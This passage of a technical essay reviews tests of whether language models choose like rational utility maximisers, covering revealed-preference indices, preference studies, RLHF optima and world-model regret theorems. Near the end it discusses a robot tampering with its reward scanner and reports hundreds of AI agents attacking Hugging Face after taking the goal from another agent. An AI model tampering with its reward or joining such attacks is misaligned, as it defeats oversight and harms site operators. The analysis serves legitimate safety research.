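Afriat's theorem also turns the search for a utility function into a set of inequalities. Let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities of the two purchases, and let λ₁ and λ₂ be positive numbers for how much an extra unit of money was worth on each occasion. A fitting utility function requires

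u₂ − u₁ ≤ λ₁ · (8 − 10) and u₁ − u₂ ≤ λ₂ · (8 − 10)

Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible.

Afriat's cost-efficiency index measures the size of the conflict. The evaluator counts a bundle as rejected only if it cost at most a fraction e of what the policy spent, then finds the largest e that removes the conflicts. Here both comparisons hold only when 8 is less than 10e, so they conflict when e is above 0.8, and the conflict disappears below that. The index is therefore 0.8, and the departure, one minus the index, is 0.2. People often interpret the departure as the share of its budget that the policy wastes, although Andrews notes that the economist Federico Echenique has objected to common interpretations of the index.

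In this example, the policy buys more of whichever good is more expensive. A preference for expensive goods would explain this, so the conflict arises only because the evaluator described outcomes by quantities and left out prices. The score, like any utility representation, depends on a description of outcomes fixed beforehand.

### Money pumps

A money-pump index measures how much a trader could extract from the conflict. In the example, the trader buys (2, 4) for 8 at the first prices and sells it to the policy for 10 at the second. The trader then buys (4, 2) for 8 at the second prices and sells it to the policy for 10 at the first. The trader's profit is 4 out of the 20 that the policy spends, so the index is 0.2.

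The two indices agree here but differ when a bundle costs exactly as much as the budget. Suppose the policy's second purchase is (3, 4), for 11. At the first prices, it would have cost 10, the same as the bundle the policy bought. The choices still conflict, because (4, 2) would have cost only 8 on the second occasion. Shrinking the budgets even slightly removes the first comparison, so Afriat's index is 1. But the trader still makes a profit of 3 on sales of 21, so the money-pump index is 0.14.

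Money-pump indices have a different weakness: a small change in a purchase can change them sharply. If the policy buys (3, 4.01) instead, it could not have afforded that bundle at the first prices, so the conflict disappears and a difference of a hundredth of a unit moves the index from 0.14 to zero. A zero on a money-pump index always means that some utility function fits the purchases. Andrews proves that a zero on Afriat's index means the same with probability one if the evaluator draws prices at random from a continuous range, the policy spends its whole budget, and each purchase depends only on its own prices and income.

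The best-known result with Afriat's index is from 2023, when Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budget problems about risk, time, sharing and food. Andrews reports an average index above 0.997 in every domain, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. Each problem involved only two goods, and the experiment used relatively few budgets.

A test with few budgets is easy to pass, so an index close to 1 means little without a random chooser's score on the same problems for comparison. In the pair of budgets above, a chooser that picks a random point on each budget line contradicts itself only one time in nine, and its average index is about 0.98. If two budgets differ only in income, no pair of purchases that uses up the money can conflict. Andrews accepts that Chen and colleagues showed their tests to be powerful enough for their purposes, but expects problems with more goods and more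 budgets to reveal more.

### Beliefs and utilities together

A policy could pass both the betting test and Afriat's test without using its probabilities to make decisions. In 2015, Echenique and Kota Saito published a test that examines probabilities and choices together. The evaluator asks the policy to divide money between tickets that each pay a dollar in one state of the world. The policy passes if a single probability distribution and a single utility function for money can explain all its purchases. Under that utility function, each extra dollar must add no more utility than the one before.

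Suppose tickets for snow and tickets for clear weather both cost $1, and the policy spends $5 on three snow tickets and two clear ones. An ideal agent would do this only if it thought snow at least as likely as clear weather. Later the clear tickets cost $2, the policy has $29, and it buys nine snow tickets and ten clear ones. An ideal agent would buy more of the ticket that costs twice as much only if it thought clear weather at least twice as likely as snow. No single probability fits both purchases. They still pass Afriat's test, because the second bundle would have cost $19 when the policy had only $5.

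For this test, Andrews proposes an index that ignores comparisons between payoffs of similar size. The conflict depends on three being more than two and ten being more than nine. It disappears once the evaluator treats payoffs as equal whenever the smaller is at least 0.9 times the larger, so the index is 0.9 and the departure is 0.1.

A policy can depart from this standard without making a mistake. Money may be worth more to it when it snows, or it may prefer known probabilities to unknown ones. Economists have developed weaker tests that allow for either possibility. Andrews found no published application of the Echenique–Saito test to a language model. The nearest evidence comes from Yamin and colleagues, who asked models for probabilities and decisions and found that the stated probabilities did not fully explain the decisions.

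### Utility Engineering and its critics

Most researchers studying language models have asked the models for their preferences directly. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact. They asked 23 models, all released by the end of 2024, which of two outcomes they would prefer, and the models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and in both orders. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used a program to select which pairs to ask about, favouring pairs whose outcomes looked close in utility.

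They then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean μ with a spread σ. The probability that the language model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. If two means differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose the better outcome 76 per cent of the time. An occasional reversal therefore counts as noise.

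Preference cycles became rarer as models grew larger, falling to fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples in the largest models, compared with 25 per cent for choices made by coin toss. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out comparisons more accurately in larger models. To test expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues compared the utility of a lottery, estimated from the model's choices, with the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The two values were closer in more capable models, even for events such as elections where the prompt gave no probabilities.

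The low cycle rate is evidence that the policy's preferences are ordered, but it also partly reflects the choice of outcomes. Any policy that consistently ranks asteroid impacts below kayaks will avoid cycles in many triples. Cycles are more likely among outcomes of nearly equal value, which a random triple seldom contains.

When a model has no clear preference between two options in a forced choice, it often picks the same letter whichever option is listed first. GPT-4o leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format does not allow it. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into an even split, and utility models that use these averages predict new comparisons markedly better. But averaging also makes indifference indistinguishable from a habit of choosing one letter. If a later task always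 lists the same option first, the averaged utilities predict that GPT-4o will choose it half the time, but it may choose it almost every time.

The team also varied the language, spelling, phrasing and labels of the questions, and put some of them after long software logs. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities correlated strongly across these versions. But utilities can correlate strongly even when some preferences reverse. If four outcomes have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 10 in one wording and 1, 0, 2 and 10 in another, the correlation is 0.98, although the preference between the first two has reversed. Andrews would count a reversal caused by rewording as a violation in itself.

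Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar challenged the main finding in 2026 with further stress tests that varied the parameters of the options. According to Andrews, they found substantial remaining incoherence, and the strength of the original result is still contested. Tan and colleagues question whether rational-choice theory is a suitable framework for language models at all. If the only problem is residual incoherence, the utility model may still be a useful approximation with a larger error, but if the framework is unsuitable, even a good fit would not be evidence of what produces the answers.

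Mazeika and colleagues also trained a linear formula to predict an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity. In large models, the utilities it predicted accounted for the model's choices nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices. The information is therefore available inside the network, but this alone does not show that the network uses it to choose.

To test whether the utilities carry over to open-ended answers, the researchers asked questions such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. This is far from what an ideal agent would do, but it shows that the ranking has some predictive value outside the A-or-B format, at least for what models say about hypothetical choices.

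### Testing the axioms one at a time

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms separately and allowed models to answer "Indifferent". To test completeness, it asked each question in both orders and recorded a violation if the model's choice depended on the order. Mazeika and colleagues treat such order-dependent choices as indifference. To test transitivity, it had models choose between pairs drawn from three options, including moral ones such as telling a lie to save a life.

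In the continuity test, models chose between $20 for certain and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10. The chance of $30 rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of five percentage points, and a model passed if it switched only once. To test independence, the researchers mixed each of two lotteries with the same third lottery and checked whether the model's preference reversed. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than those that answered immediately.

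Several of these tests are weak. The continuity and independence questions included an instruction to maximise monetary gain, so the correct answer to the continuity question is to switch at 50 per cent, where the gamble is worth $20 on average. This tests arithmetic and obedience more than the model's own attitude to risk. One independence question offered a 67 per cent chance of $30 or a 67 per cent chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases, so anyone who prefers more money to less would pick the first. Maurice Allais devised a more demanding comparison in the 1950s. Many people prefer a certain prize to a probable larger one, but reverse their preference when both chances shrink in the same proportion.

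In later tasks, Tak and colleagues did not instruct the models to maximise. But when Qwen3-4B, a small open model, reasoned first, it came close to choosing by expected monetary value, switching from the safe option to the gamble roughly where their expected values were equal. When models did not reason first, they often responded only weakly to the difference in expected value.

The same experiments contain a possible money pump. The researchers asked for the lowest price at which a model would sell an object such as a mug, and the highest price it would pay for one. In every model tested, the average selling price was below the average buying price, the opposite of the usual human pattern. If a model would sell a mug for $8 and buy it back for $10, a trader could repeat the two trades and make $2 each time.

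Other summary figures can also mislead. Most models nearly always preferred an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls to one with unknown proportions, which Tak and colleagues interpret as aversion to unknown probabilities. But only red balls paid, so a model that expected the unknown urn to contain few red balls would make the same choice while maximising expected utility. The tester has to repeat the question with black as the winning colour to rule this out. One version of the model Olmo 3 seemed indifferent between the urns, but its choices mostly followed the random order in which the options appeared.

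A hypothetical offer of money also may not measure a preference for money. When Qwen3-8B had to choose between receiving $20 and $30, it produced a long passage about whether an AI can receive money. The passage's conclusion was "Indifferent", but the model then answered with the $30 option.

### Decisions in tasks

One remedy is to make the choice affect what the model has to do next. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models sequences of nine contracts to write short programs. A correct program earned a notional dollar and an incorrect one cost a dollar. The model stated its probability of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it had to write the program. The researchers selected the programs so that a model had an even chance of being able to write each one.

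For each level of accumulated profit w, they found the stated probability p that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. A rational agent is indifferent at that threshold, so

p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w)

The scale of utility is arbitrary, so we can set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. If the threshold at zero profit is 0.7, then 0.7 + 0.3 · u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) is about −2.33. Losing a dollar counts more than twice as much as gaining one. An agent that cared only about average profit would have a threshold of 0.5.

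Such thresholds accounted for nearly all the decisions, and all the models were risk-averse. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose approximately rationally, given their stated probabilities. Those probabilities were much too high, even after repeated failures. A stated probability of 0.8 implies an average profit of 60 cents per contract, but a model that can complete only half the contracts makes nothing on average if it accepts them all. With perfect foresight, it would decline the half it would fail and make an average of 50 cents per offer. A policy can therefore be close to expected-utility maximisation by its own probabilities and still have large regret.

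The evidence of rationality is also weaker than the fit suggests. The prompt told models to maximise profit and to decline any contract they were not confident about, so the measured risk aversion may come from the instructions. A model that accepts every contract fits a threshold perfectly. The stated probability came immediately before the decision in the same reply, which could make the two agree even if neither reflects a stable belief. It is no additional evidence that the estimated utility functions increase with profit. Rearranging the equation gives

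p · [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − p) · [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

so any thresholds strictly between 0 and 1 produce an increasing function.

*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, 2026) measures regret directly as "rational value risk", the expected utility of ideal answers minus that of the policy's answers. For mathematics and programming, a correct answer has utility 1 and an incorrect one 0, and the ideal scores 1, so the gap is the error rate. Qian and He usually sampled 64 answers to each problem. Qwen2.5-72B had a gap of 0.042 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.885 on recent competition problems from MathArena. The much newer GPT-5.5 had a gap of 0.431 on MathArena.

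Qian and He call this gap irrationality, but much of it could be inability, since the ideal solves every problem. Their experiment with majority voting partly separates the two. On MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's gap was 0.451 when they took the most common of two answers and 0.212 with 32. The weights were the same, so the right answer could often be the model's most frequent one even when a single attempt was wrong.

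Open-ended conversation has no answer key, so a stronger model's answers stood in for the ideal and a language model judged the responses. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B's gap was 0.122 when it judged its own answers and 0.402 when a larger model judged them. Regret always depends on a utility function, and changing the judge changes that function.

### From tested choices to untested ones

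A perfect score on one of the consistency tests guarantees that some objective fits the answers collected. Andrews points out that no further test of the same kind of rationality could then reject the policy on the same data. But the objectives that fit those data can predict different choices on new data. Suppose a policy with 10 to spend buys (2, 6) at prices (2, 1) and (6, 2) at prices (1, 2). Neither bundle was affordable when it bought the other, so Afriat's index is 1. Now suppose both goods cost 1. If the policy has 8 to spend, the utility functions that fit its earlier purchases allow it to buy between two and six units of the first good. If it has 10 to spend, they allow any split that includes some of each good.

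The earlier purchases can therefore narrow an untested choice considerably or hardly at all, even if the policy keeps maximising a single utility function. The data don't guarantee that it will. With 8 to spend, it could buy (1, 7), which conflicts with its first purchase, and the earlier score of 1 doesn't limit how often such conflicts occur.

A small misfit can also become a large error in a claim derived from the utilities. Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves of the form a · ln(N) + b to the utility of N units of various goods and used them to calculate exchange rates. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. For two goods with the same a, the exchange rate is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their values of b. If a is 0.2, an error of 0.1 in d changes the rate by a factor of 1.65, and an error of 0.46 changes it by a factor of ten.

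Random sampling does give a genuine error bound, for a limited set of cases. Qian and He prove one for their gap. If they draw M problems at random, sample K answers to each and check them without error, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate differs from the true average gap by at most

√(2 ln(6/δ) / M) + √(2 ln(6/δ) / (MK))

With 1,000 problems, 64 answers to each and δ = 0.05, that comes to 0.11. The bound applies only to further problems from the same source. It would hold for GSM8K but would not predict that the gap for Qwen2.5-72B rises from 0.042 to 0.885 on MathArena. Extending it to a new source requires an assumption about how the new problems relate to the old ones.

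Even within one source, the bound applies to an average over problems. A gap of 0.042 could come from a policy that fails about 4 per cent of the time on every problem or from one that always fails on one problem in 24. If those problems make up one recognisable type, the policy's regret on that type is 1.

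## Limits of training and of competence

Testing a policy on randomly sampled problems bounds its regret only on problems from the same source. Many arguments about AI are meant to apply more widely. They treat the ideal agent as a limit that a policy should come to resemble with enough training or competence. This inference works for some properties and fails for others, even in elementary geometry.

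### Limit properties and limit systems

Norton takes a sphere of radius 1 and stretches it in one direction into an ellipsoid of half-length a. When a is large, the surface area is close to π²a and the volume is 4πa/3, so the ratio of area to volume tends to 3π/4, or about 2.36. Stretching the sphere without end produces an infinite cylinder of radius 1, whose ratio is 2. Using the cylinder to estimate the ratio for a very long ellipsoid would therefore give a figure 15 per cent too low, and the error would not shrink for longer ellipsoids.

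The gap arises because the ellipsoid tapers over its whole length. Any stretch of fixed length near the middle looks more like a cylinder as *a* grows, but the ratio depends on the entire shape, and the ellipsoid always fills two-thirds of its enclosing cylinder. Similarly, a policy could become indistinguishable from the ideal agent in every situation that testers examine, while a property that depends on all situations, such as its worst regret, stays the same.

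An infinite cylinder closely approximates a long capsule, which is a cylinder with a half-sphere on each end. If the radius is 1 and the straight part has length a, the capsule's ratio of surface area to volume exceeds the infinite cylinder's ratio of 2 by exactly 4/(3a + 4). The difference is 0.12 for a length of 10 and 0.0013 for a length of 1,000. The same ratio for a sphere of radius r is 3/r, which tends to zero as the sphere grows, but no infinite sphere exists to have a ratio of zero, because every point in space is a finite distance from the centre.

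An infinite system can also have properties that no finite system has. For example, an infinite row of masses joined by springs can start moving spontaneously, violating conservation of energy, while a finite row stays at rest unless disturbed. Norton argues that physicists often think they are describing an infinite system when they are only approximating large finite ones.

In *Infinite Idealizations in Science*, Fletcher, Palacios and colleagues count perfectly rational agents among the familiar idealisations, along with point masses and isolated populations. They also discuss Michael Strevens's work on genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is from one generation to the next. Geneticists often remove drift by assuming an infinite population. If half the gene copies in a population of 50 are of one type, that share typically changes by about 5 percentage points in a generation.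 In a population of 5,000, it changes by about half a point, so the assumption causes little error over a few generations. The error becomes large over a long enough period because, without selection or mutation, one type eventually disappears from any finite population, while the shares in an infinite one never change.

A limit supports a claim about a finite system only if the property in the claim converges to its value in the limit and we know how fast. Whether a trained policy meets these conditions depends on the property. Its reward during training may converge even if its goal, or its behaviour in rare situations, does not.

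### Convergence in simple policies and in large networks

We can calculate how fast training changes a policy with a single weight. Suppose the delivery robot takes the short cut with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the weight, and receives an average reward of 0.7 for the short cut and 0.6 for the main road. Its overall average reward is 0.6 + 0.1p. The slope with respect to x is 0.1 · p(1 − p), and each training step adds η times this slope to x, where η is the learning rate.

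With η = 1 and a start at even odds, p reaches 0.99 after roughly 1,100 steps and 0.999 after roughly 10,000. After many steps t, the regret is about 1/t. So p approaches its limit at a known rate, but the rate depends heavily on the starting point. If the robot initially takes the short cut one time in a million, the slope is so small that reaching even odds takes about ten million steps.

Similar results exist for tabular policies, which have separate weights for every situation. Jincheng Mei and colleagues proved in 2020 that if training covers every situation, exact gradient steps reduce the regret of such a policy in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps. However, the constant in front of 1/t can be very large. Gen Li and colleagues showed in 2021 that in some problems with long chains of decisions, the number of steps needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

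Behaviour in rare situations also converges late. If snow appears in one training example in a thousand and has its own weight, the robot needs about a thousand times as many steps to learn what to do in snow as it would if every example contained snow, yet the delay barely affects its average regret. Levine describes a hypothetical inequality-proving tool that fails on zero denominators because they seldom appeared in its training examples.

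Training can do no better than the best policy a neural network's weights can express, and each weight affects many situations. Suppose that half of all days are snowy, that the short cut is worth only 0.5 on those days, and that the robot has one weight for all weather. Its average reward is then 0.6 whatever the weight is. A chooser that could tell snowy days from the rest would average 0.65, so the robot's regret is 0.05 however long training lasts.

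Large networks can express far more, but nobody has proved that ordinary training finds their best policy. The standard theorems for gradient descent on such networks guarantee only that the slope becomes small at some point during training. A small slope is weak evidence of a good policy. For example, the robot that takes the short cut one time in a million has a slope of one ten-millionth but almost the largest possible regret. Theorists have proved that training drives the loss to zero in extremely wide networks, but in the best-understood proofs each weight barely moves from its random starting value. Even with zero loss, many algorithms could fit the training data, and Levine asks mathematicians which of them the network has learned.

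Engineers have measured how the loss of language models falls as developers increase the amount of data, the number of weights and the computation. The curves are fairly smooth, and extending them gives useful forecasts for somewhat larger models. These forecasts cover only the loss, which is the average surprisal of text under the model's predictions. It equals the divergence between those predictions and human writing, plus a constant for the unpredictability of the writing itself. The end point of this first stage of training is therefore a perfect predictor of human text, which is not an expected-utility maximiser. If 30 per cent of the people who write about a puzzle give the same wrong answer, the perfect predictor gives that answer a probability of 0.3.

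### Optimal reward and the policy's goal

In reinforcement learning, the end point is a policy with the highest possible reward. It is tempting to conclude that such a policy has reward as its goal. The update rule shows why this does not follow. In its simplest form, after the policy π takes action a in situation s and receives reward R, the program changes the weights by

θ ← θ + η · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

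R determines how far the weights move and whether the action becomes more or less probable, but the policy does not receive R as an input unless engineers supply it.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, developed this point in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, to which Levine refers readers. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, it has mostly been processing images of rubbish and bins when the reward arrives. Training therefore strengthens its responses to those images, without requiring it to represent the reward.

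Suppose the delivery robot earns a reward of 1 whenever a scanner at the customer's door registers a parcel. One policy might have the goal of delivering parcels, another of making scanners beep, and another of getting a high number in the reward register. All three earn the maximum reward on every training run where these outcomes coincide. Reward can therefore converge to the same value for policies with different goals, and an ideal agent whose utility function is the reward is only one of several possible results of training.

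Critics can reply that the goals coincide only while the robot cannot tamper with the scanner. If tampering is possible and earns more reward than delivery, the policy with the highest reward tampers. This is true of the optimal policy, but Turner's argument concerns what training finds on the way to it. If an untrained robot tampers on one run in a trillion, a million training runs have only about a one-in-a-million chance of including any tampering, and an update cannot strengthen an action that never occurred. A language model that has read about scanners might try tampering much sooner. The disagreement is therefore largely about exploration, and developers can gather evidence on it by counting how often tampering occurs during training.

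### The penalised optimum

When developers train language models on human feedback, they seldom maximise reward alone. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is the model as it was before this stage. Write π₀ for the reference policy, r(a) for the reward of answer a, and β for the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀)

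where KL(π‖π₀) is the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the answers that π gives. The policy that maximises this score has a simple form:

π*(a) = π₀(a) · e^(r(a)/β) / Z

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, and Z makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.01, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 favours the better answer by odds of e^(0.1) to 1, so it chooses that answer 52.5 per cent of the time. It does so 73 per cent of the time at β = 0.01 and 99.995 per cent at β = 0.001. Each of these policies is exactly optimal for its own training objective. A reader who knows that training has converged can therefore infer almost nothing about how closely the policy resembles a reward maximiser without also knowing β and the size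 of the reward gaps.

Choosing the worse answer so often is not a mistake for the policy at β = 0.1, because always giving the better one would raise the average reward by less than 0.005 and the penalty by almost 0.07. An expected-utility maximiser with utility r would never gain by randomising between answers of different value, so even a perfectly trained policy of this type differs from the ideal agent.

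The optimal policy also depends on the reference probabilities. Suppose the better answer has a reference probability of one in a million. At β = 0.001, the penalised optimum chooses it about 2 per cent of the time. If its reference probability is zero, the optimum never chooses it, for any reward and any positive β. At β = 0, a maximiser would always choose it. As with the ellipsoid, the optimal policies do not converge to the optimal policy of the limit system. A language model gives every text a probability above zero, but that probability can be extremely small. An answer with a reference probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ needs a reward advantage of about 115β to reach even odds with the rest.

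Real training stops short of the penalised optimum, but the resulting error has a proven bound. If a policy's penalised score is ε below the maximum, then KL(π‖π*) is exactly ε/β. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability that the policy gives to any set of answers differs from the optimum's by at most √(ε/(2β)). With ε = 0.002 and β = 0.1, the difference is at most 0.1. With the same ε and β = 0.001, the bound is 1, which is no restriction. A weaker penalty brings the optimum closer to the ideal agent, but it also loosens the bound on how far a policy with a given shortfall can be from that optimum.

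To use the bound, developers need to know ε, and for a language model they generally cannot calculate it, because Z is a sum over an astronomical number of possible texts. (The reward is also a learned score with errors of its own, which can do much more damage than imperfect optimisation.)

### A regret theorem with a stated rate

Theorems about competence can avoid the uncertainties of training because their premise is how well the policy performs, not how it was trained. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves one with a stated rate. It is a companion to the theorem about the doctor's assistant program that chose between two treatments, but here the experimenter varies the goal in a fixed environment instead of altering the environment while the goal stays fixed.

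The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Taking an action in a given state leads to each next state with a fixed probability, called a transition probability. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. An example of a sequence is reaching the depot eventually and then getting through the short cut on the next step. A goal's depth n is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

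A goal-conditioned agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far as inputs and returns an action. For their theorem, Richens and colleagues assume that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. If the best possible policy would succeed half the time and δ is 0.1, the agent has to succeed at least 45 per cent of the time. They do not assume that the agent satisfies any axioms of rationality.

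Their proof treats competence as a series of bets. Suppose an experimenter wants to recover P, the probability that the short cut gets the robot through. The experimenter gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways: turn left first and then get through at most k times in 25 attempts, or turn right first and then get through more than k times. The first turn does not affect the attempts but commits the robot to one of the two options, so a robot that knows the odds will choose the option more likely to succeed.

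The experimenter repeats the test with increasing values of k. At first "more than k" is the better bet, and eventually "at most k" is. The ideal robot changes from right to left when k reaches the median number of successes. If P is 0.7, the median is 18, and the experimenter's estimate is (18 − 0.5)/25 = 0.70. A robot with δ = 0.1 may also change at k = 17, because the two bets are then almost equally likely to win (0.488 and 0.512). That would give an estimate of 0.66. The robot cannot change at 16 or wait until 19 without breaking its regret bound.

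Each attempt uses two sub-goals and the first turn uses one, so 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51. For any depth above 1 and any δ below 1, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error limit is about 0.105 when P is 0.5. Halving the limit takes four times as many attempts. Greater depth can also make up for poor performance. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy. Its error can be up to 0.32 at depth 51, but at depth 451 the limit is again 0.105. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n plus a term in 1/n.

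The same formula gives a much worse result for rare events. When P is 0.01, the error limit at n = 51 and δ = 0.1 is 0.021, about twice the probability. In 78 per cent of runs of 25 attempts, an event with a 1 per cent chance never happens, so the best bet is always "at most k", even for k = 0. A robot that considered the event impossible would make the same choices, as would one that put its probability at 2 per cent. Goals would need about 22,000 sub-goals to bring the error limit down to a tenth of the true probability. An agent can thus meet a demanding standard of competence without having learned about an accident that has a 1 per cent chance per trip, even though such an accident happens about ten times in a thousand trips.

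The premise also takes a lot of work to check. The proof needs only the either-or goals, not every goal of the given depth, but there is a set of them for each combination of state, action and next state. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 such combinations. With 25 attempts per goal, that makes 50,000 goals. A clever search over k reduces the number of queries needed, but a guarantee still has to cover all of these goals. If the states were camera images, there would be far too many goals to check.

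Richens and colleagues ran their experiment in a random environment of this size. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random actions, ten agents for each amount, and recovered transition probabilities from the agents' choices with a simplified version of the algorithm. At depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its δ was 1 and the theorem gave no bound, but the recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average.

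This is encouraging for agents that fail the worst-case premise. However, each agent in the experiment had an explicit world model, which it learned from the random steps and used to compute its bets. The algorithm had no access to that model, so the experiment shows that choices can reveal a model that engineers built in. It leaves open how well the method works on a network without a separate model.

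The results also show that asking about longer goals improves the estimate only as long as the agent is competent at them. For the most trained agents, the error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200, but was still 0.031 at depth 600. The remaining error was probably in the agents' own models. With 10,000 training steps, an agent had tried each action in each state about 100 times, and a frequency based on 100 trials is typically wrong by a few percentage points.

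A second theorem covers myopic agents, which are competent only at goals they must achieve on the next step. Even an optimal myopic agent's choices place no limit on any transition probability. If a robot picks the short cut, this shows only that the short cut is at least as likely to work as the main road, and both chances could be 0.9 or both 0.1. Long sequences of attempts let the experimenter narrow down these chances by comparing one road with a graded series of bets, much as the spinner made it possible to measure the robot's probability of snow.

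Richens and colleagues conclude that every general agent must have a world model, by which they mean that its policy contains the information needed to predict the environment. As with the companion theorem, it does not follow that the agent uses this information to plan. If the premise is instead that the agent is nearly optimal according to its own world model, right or wrong, the algorithm recovers that model. If a robot's map shows a bridge that no longer exists, for example, the algorithm would return the mistaken map.

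### Average regret, random choices and hidden states

A language model samples its answers, and its developers usually know its average score but not its worst one. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves similar results for such policies, starting from a single bet. If one side wins with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3, a policy that picks the worse side with probability w wins with probability 0.7 − 0.4w. Its regret, as a share of the best achievable, is 0.57w. A policy with an average regret of 0.05 on bets like this therefore picks the worse side at most 9 per cent of the time. If the chances are 0.51 and 0.49, a policy can pick the worse side every time and still keep its regret below 0.05.

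To recover a transition probability, Nayebi uses the either-or goals again, but adds up the policy's probabilities of betting on "more than k" instead of looking for a single change. Let N be the number of attempts and d the average regret over all the goals. For any margin g between 0 and 0.5, the average error is at most

√((1 + 2g)/(1 − 2g)) / √N + d · (1 + 2g)/(4g)

plus a term that shrinks as 1/N. The margin separates clear bets from near coin-flips, and it is free to take whatever value makes the bound smallest.

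Weakening the premise loosens the limit on error. With 25 attempts and an average regret of 0.1, the best choice of g gives a limit of about 0.48, compared with 0.105 under the worst-case premise. More attempts shrink the first part of the formula but not the second, which is always larger than the average regret, d. If the average regret is 0.1, then no depth of goal can guarantee an average error below 0.1. However long the goals are, an agent could have mastered most of its environment and know nothing about the rest.

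Many real agents also see only part of their environment. Two different arrangements of hidden states can produce the same observations for every goal of limited depth, so no experimenter could recover the hidden transition probabilities from choices alone. Nayebi asks instead what the agent must be able to predict about its future observations. In each test, the agent bets on whether a specified event will follow a specified series of actions.

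An agent with low average regret on these bets usually picks the likelier side when the odds are clear. Its choices do not reveal the odds themselves, because the best bet is the same whether an event has a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi addresses this by offering each event against lotteries with different chances of winning. With ten lotteries, at chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, an ideal agent that gives the event a probability of 0.62 prefers it to six of them, which gives an estimate of 0.6. With K lotteries and an average regret of d, the mean squared error is at most 2d + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and a regret of 0.005, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most about 0.11.

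The theorem about memory is easier to apply. Suppose a robot reaches the same junction twice, having heard once that the bridge ahead is open, which gives crossing a 0.9 chance of success, and once that it is closed, which gives a 0.1 chance. If the robot's memory does not distinguish the two histories, it has to bet the same way both times, and its average regret over the pair is at least 0.44. A lower average proves that the robot retains something about the bridge. But if only one test in a hundred involves the bridge, forgetting it adds just 0.0044 to the average regret over all tests.

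What an agent must remember or predict therefore depends on the tests. Nayebi remarks that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test. Another result is that two agents with different architectures should end up with equivalent memories if their regret tends to zero on the same tests and they store no unnecessary distinctions. This resembles the universality that Rice appeals to in defending idealised models. However, the result holds only in that limit, and there is no obvious reason why a large network would discard every distinction it does not need.

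### What the regret theorems leave open about goals

Levine points out that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb. Accurately predicting how the wind will move the drone is useful for both deliveries, so evidence that the drone can make this prediction is not evidence about its goal.

Richens and colleagues compare their result with two related calculations. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their algorithm derives a world model from a policy and a goal. In the regret theorems, the experimenter gives the agent its goal, and the premise is that the agent pursues it competently. Recovering the transition probabilities therefore cannot show which goal the agent would pursue if nobody assigned one, or if two people assigned conflicting ones.

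A trained policy can also adopt goals from unexpected sources. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. According to Levine, they adopted the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent, and no human supplied it. If a policy accepts goals as inputs, a utility function inferred from its behaviour on one assignment may poorly predict its behaviour on the next.

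These theorems are still useful in arguments about risk, many of which assume that an advanced system would understand the consequences of its actions, such as what happens after someone presses an off switch. High competence on varied, multi-step goals that involve the switch would support that assumption, with a calculable error. Showing that the system would prefer one consequence to another requires separate evidence.

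### Guarantees without a usable rate

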